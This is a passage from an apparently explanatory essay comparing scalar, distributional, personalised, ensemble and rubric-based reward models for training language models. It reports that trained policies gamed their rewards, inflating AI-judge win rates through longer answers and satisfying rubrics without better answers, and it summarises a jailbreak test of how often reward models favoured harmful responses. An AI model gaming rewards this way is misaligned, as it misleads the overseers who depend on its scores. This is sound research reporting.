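| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rates, which are higher for the general preference model in all 12 comparisons across the three rounds. But the policies trained with it also wrote longer answers every time, by 17% to 65% in the final round, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. After the benchmark's correction for length, the Bradley-Terry reward model has the higher win rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On this evidence, training with the more expressive general preference model mostly made the answers longer.

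More recent Nash methods do little to change this comparison. Horwitz and colleagues note that several successors to Nash-MD, including INPO, MPO and EGPO, all optimise the same expected win rate. They differ mainly in how they reach the equilibrium, so an improvement from one to the next is not a gain over reward-based training.

Horwitz and colleagues object to the expected win rate itself, because an average can hide serious failures. Suppose one response beats every rival 60% of the time, while another always beats half of its rivals but beats the other half only 20% of the time. Both average 60%, but over the worst half of its matchups the second averages only 20%. Their risk-sensitive game replaces the average with a measure from mathematical finance that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The main version applies this measure to the opponent's responses, but developers can also apply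 it to prompts or groups of annotators. One policy can still find the equilibrium by playing against itself, so developers don't need to train a second model.

In the experiments, the risk-sensitive policies' preference win rates were not statistically significantly lower than those of risk-neutral policies. Their win rates on safety improved consistently, including on kinds of harm held out from training. These results support changing what the game optimises, but they do not show whether training through the game works better than training on a score.

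## Can a richer reward model lose less?

Developers can also keep scoring responses but record more than one number for each. With unlimited data and a flexible network, a fitted model depends on the sampling distribution only where it cannot match people's choices, so a model that can match more patterns should depend on it less. Most of these methods still reduce the numbers to one before training a policy.

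### A distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for information that affects people's choices but never reaches the reward model. In their example, the hidden context is the income of a company's customers. The company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from these customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less.

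Their remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a range of possible scores. The simpler version outputs a mean m and a variance v, and predicts

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B))),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Training uses ordinary comparisons and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. A large variance pulls the prediction towards 50%, which lets this version fit the earlier 55%, 90%, 60% example exactly. One exact fit is:

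| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Bottom 1% of scores lie below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a different approach that divides readers | 0.25 | 1.00 | −2.07 |
| B, a correct explanation | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| C, the same explanation with an error | 0 | 0.07 | −0.16 |

Every exact fit ranks the means A, B, C, so the ranking no longer depends on how often annotators saw each pair.

This version cannot represent a majority cycle, because a majority always prefers the response with the higher mean. A second version, categorical DPL, assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels and can represent some cycles. But it treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, although one person usually judges both responses. In the earlier table, three people scored A at 2, 4 and 9 and B at 1, 6 and 8, and two of the three preferred A. If the two scores are drawn independently, A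 scores higher in only five of the nine possible pairs, or 56%. No three independent distributions can form a cycle in which every majority exceeds 62%, so categorical DPL cannot fit the cycle with two-thirds majorities. Its fit to that cycle can still vary with the sampling distribution.

### The jailbreak test

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The pooled data do not show which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers paired a safe response with a harmful one for each of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. They then counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher.

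| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, ranked by the bottom 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranked by the bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

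DPL on its own did worse than the standard model. The improvement came from ranking responses by the low end of their score distributions, which penalises a response that scores badly under either instruction. DPL also detected that the data mixed two standards. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

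The test used existing responses and did not train a policy. A trained policy might have found new harmful responses that the reward model overrated. A cautious ranking can also go against the majority. In the 55%, 90%, 60% example, a majority prefers A to both alternatives, but ranking by the bottom 1% puts A last, below the explanation with an error.

### Ratings from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gets a distribution over ratings from a language model without adding an output layer. The model rates a response from 1 to 9, and the method uses the probability the model assigns to each digit. Training raises the probability that the chosen response's rating exceeds the rejected one's.

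A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. In a more controlled comparison, the same base model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points lower. Labelling some responses as good, normal or bad also improved the ratings' calibration, cutting the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

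In use, however, the reward model returns the average rating. A response that everyone rates 5 gets the same reward as one that half the population rates 1 and the other half rates 9. The distribution improves accuracy a little, but a policy trained on the average receives no information about disagreement.

### A reward function for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) keeps track of which person made each choice. An encoder compresses a few of a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers, z. The reward model then scores a response y for that user as r(y, z), and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to each user separately. Training fits the encoder and the reward model together, with a KL penalty that keeps z close to a standard distribution. In the three-person table, this would remove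 the cycle, because each person's choices fit one set of scores.

The researchers built artificial users from UltraFeedback's separate ratings. In the two-user test, one user always preferred the more helpful response and the other always preferred the more honest one. With Llama 2 7B, the personalised model predicted 76% of their choices, compared with 47% for a Bradley-Terry model and 50% for DPL. With four users and the smaller GPT-2, the personalised model predicted 61% and the other two 53% each. The researchers removed pairs on which all the users agreed, so a shared score could hardly beat chance in the two-user test. The results show that a few answers can identify a user when users' tastes differ sharply, but not how often real users differ that much.

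Results with human raters are less encouraging. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to predict human ratings of personalised answers, but their predictions correlated with the ratings at only about 0.3. Strong language models used as judges did no better. Trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the error may come from asking people to rate answers written for someone else. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on personal preferences, the best general-purpose model scored below 76% accuracy in every subject area.

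Rescaling a richer model's scores can make them depend on the sampling distribution again. Poddar and colleagues found that different users' scores were on very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for everybody, so they replaced each score with the response's average predicted chance of beating a fixed set of alternatives from the data. For any one user, this keeps the order of the responses but makes the gaps between their scores depend on the alternatives.

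### Sets of reward functions without user labels

Many datasets do not record who made each choice. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, look for a set of reward functions that each satisfy a different combination of recorded preferences. Their algorithm shuffles the comparisons and starts with many candidate reward functions. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first comparison, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any comparison that would eliminate all the remaining candidates. When two comparisons conflict, the earlier one takes priority. The algorithm repeats this with new shuffles and makes small random changes to the surviving candidates, which produces a varied set.

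In the jailbreak test, the average of these reward functions scored the harmful response higher 17.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the standard model. Using the tenth percentile of their scores instead reduced the rate to 15.0%, slightly worse than the best DPL result. The method adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model, which took less than an hour on one processor for a 7-billion-parameter model. Unlike DPL, it keeps each point of view's scores linked across responses. But common kinds of comparison are more likely to come early in a shuffle, so the sampling distribution still affects which candidates remain.

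Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) set a more exact target in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. An ensemble of reward functions is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of its members that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For example, three equally weighted members that rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B exactly reproduce the cycle in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

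An ensemble can be much smaller than the population for the same reason a poll can. If we ask 25 randomly chosen people about a pair, the average squared error in the estimated share who prefer the first response is at most 1/(4 · 25), or 0.01. Some ensemble of 25 reward functions must therefore do at least that well on average over pairs. A number of members proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared error at or below ε, and some populations need far fewer. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists if P ≠ NP. Halpern and colleagues instead build an approximate one by fitting the first reward model to the vote shares, then fitting each new one to the remaining error and readjusting the weights each time.

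They tested this on four datasets with several votes per pair, one of which used model-based scores instead of human votes. Ensembles of two to four members had a lower squared error than any single reward function could achieve by predicting that everyone prefers its higher-scoring response. This baseline is weak because it cannot predict a split vote. If 70% of people prefer A, its squared error is at least 0.09, while a Bradley-Terry model can predict 70% exactly for a single pair. The experiment therefore supports using ensembles to produce varied policies, but it does not show that they predict votes better than ordinary reward models.

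An ensemble can also match the preference split on every pair without matching the full rankings. Suppose half the members rank the responses A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A. Every pair splits 50/50, and B is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B, every pair still splits 50/50, but B is now the favourite of half the members and A of none. Pairwise data cannot distinguish these two ensembles. A small ensemble also depends on the sampling distribution, because its training target averages errors over pairs drawn from the base policy, which gives common pairs more weight.

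### Scores for named criteria

A rubric makes the reasons for a score explicit. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt comes with a list of criteria, and a language model marks whether a response meets each one. The reward is

r(y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(y) / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. In an alternative version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall score, so the weighing takes place inside the judge.

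Either way, the policy receives one number, and high marks on some criteria can make up for a serious failure on another. Suppose a rubric for a medical question weights recommending emergency care at 5, and clarity, a polite tone and an explanation of the symptoms at 2 each. A response that meets only the last three scores 6/11, or 0.55, while one that only recommends emergency care scores 0.45. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem compensation. A rubric could instead group criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets all the criteria in a group.

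People can inspect and dispute explicit weights, and developers can change them without collecting new comparisons. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, gives different weights to different types of case and can switch off a whole group of criteria by setting its weight to zero. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on overall choices also trades safety against helpfulness, but nobody chose how much each one counts.

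However, a criterion's influence on the overall score may not match its stated weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad responses more sharply on one criterion than on another. If a judge gives polite responses 0.9 and impolite ones 0.1, but accurate responses 0.6 and inaccurate ones 0.4, politeness counts four times as much as accuracy even when the two have equal weights.

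A policy can also over-optimise a rubric, as it can a learned preference score, by learning to satisfy the rubric without giving better answers. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

A rubric's criteria depend on which responses annotators compared if developers derive the rubric from those comparisons, but not if experts write it in advance. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), for example, generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and checks whether they support the recorded preference. A rubric derived this way is unlikely to include a fault that never distinguished two responses in the data.

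### Written judgments and automatic checks

Generative reward models write out an assessment before they give a grade. Their training can still involve people. *EnGRICH* (2026) used human critiques to improve such graders on seven benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead trains a grader to match the median verdict of several leading language models. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains one to judge the work of coding agents, rewarding it when its yes-or-no verdict matches the test results. It can leave human preferences out of the grader's training only because the tests define success.

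Developers can also use the result of a check as the reward. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) defines a verifiable reward as 1 if a response passes an automatic verifier and 0 otherwise. Running tests or checking a proof gives the same result regardless of which other responses annotators have seen. But two programs that pass the same tests may differ in clarity, and a correct proof may be hard to follow. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that checking correctness does not determine what to reward or by how much, since developers may also care about style or length.

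Learned preference scores are now used alongside these methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, still describes Bradley-Terry as the most common basis for training reward models. But *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent reports from laboratories that use rubrics, generative graders and programmatic checks in large-scale training. Kili Technology, a company that sells data-labelling services, reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model instead of a scalar one for tasks that are hard to verify. This reduced the need for human labels, though the grader still required data based on rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards did better than either alone. None of these sources shows what share of training relies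 on a single learned preference score.

A grader that reads two responses and picks one is a preference model, whether or not it explains its choice, so it can produce cycles. A grader that scores a whole group at once cannot produce a cycle within that group, but a response's position may change when the other responses in the group change.

Reinforcement learning with a pairwise grader still needs a number for each response. One natural choice is the share of other responses it beats. If the other responses come from a fixed dataset, training raises an average win rate, which depends on the sampling distribution just as fitted scores do. If they come from the current policy, the share estimates P(y ≻ π), the quantity that Nash methods raise through self-play.

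### Someone still has to choose

A defender of scalar rewards can object that richer models only postpone the difficult step, since an assistant must still answer each prompt. The formula behind DPO supports this, because any policy that produces only responses possible under the reference policy is optimal for some set of scores. One number per response can therefore represent any final decision about how often to give each answer, including a mix of several, but not the disagreement that led to that decision.

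A developer with a richer record has to choose a rule for using it. Here are the scores from the three-person table again, with four possible rules.

| Rule | A (2, 4, 9) | B (1, 6, 8) | C (3, 5, 7) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 5 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Highest minimum | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| Highest median | 4 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Highest maximum | 9 | 8 | 7 | A |

Even with a complete record, any of the three responses can win. The survey by Halpern and colleagues makes a similar point about written constitutions, which set out principles for a model's behaviour. People have to combine their views to write the principles, and someone still has to decide what to do when two of them conflict.

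Developers already make such choices when they prepare ordinary preference data. According to the same survey, many prominent projects reduce several annotators' votes on a pair to a single majority label. If they then fit Bradley-Terry scores to these labels, the scores rank responses by how many others each beats by majority (Copeland's voting rule) instead of by average win rate. In the 55%, 90%, 60% example with equal sampling, this moves A from second place to first.

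The objection is correct when everyone gets the same answer, but the extra information is still useful. A developer who keeps a record of the disagreement can compare several rules, change the rule later, or have the assistant offer more than one answer. Averaging the scores into one gives up most of these options. In the jailbreak test, DPL helped only when the researchers used the low end of the distribution.

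Personalisation goes further because two users can receive different answers instead of a compromise. According to the survey, personalisation may also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs. It works best when an answer mainly affects the person who asked, for example when the choice is between a short explanation and a detailed one. If a user asks for help harming another person, a reward function fitted to the user's own preferences does not account for the person at risk.
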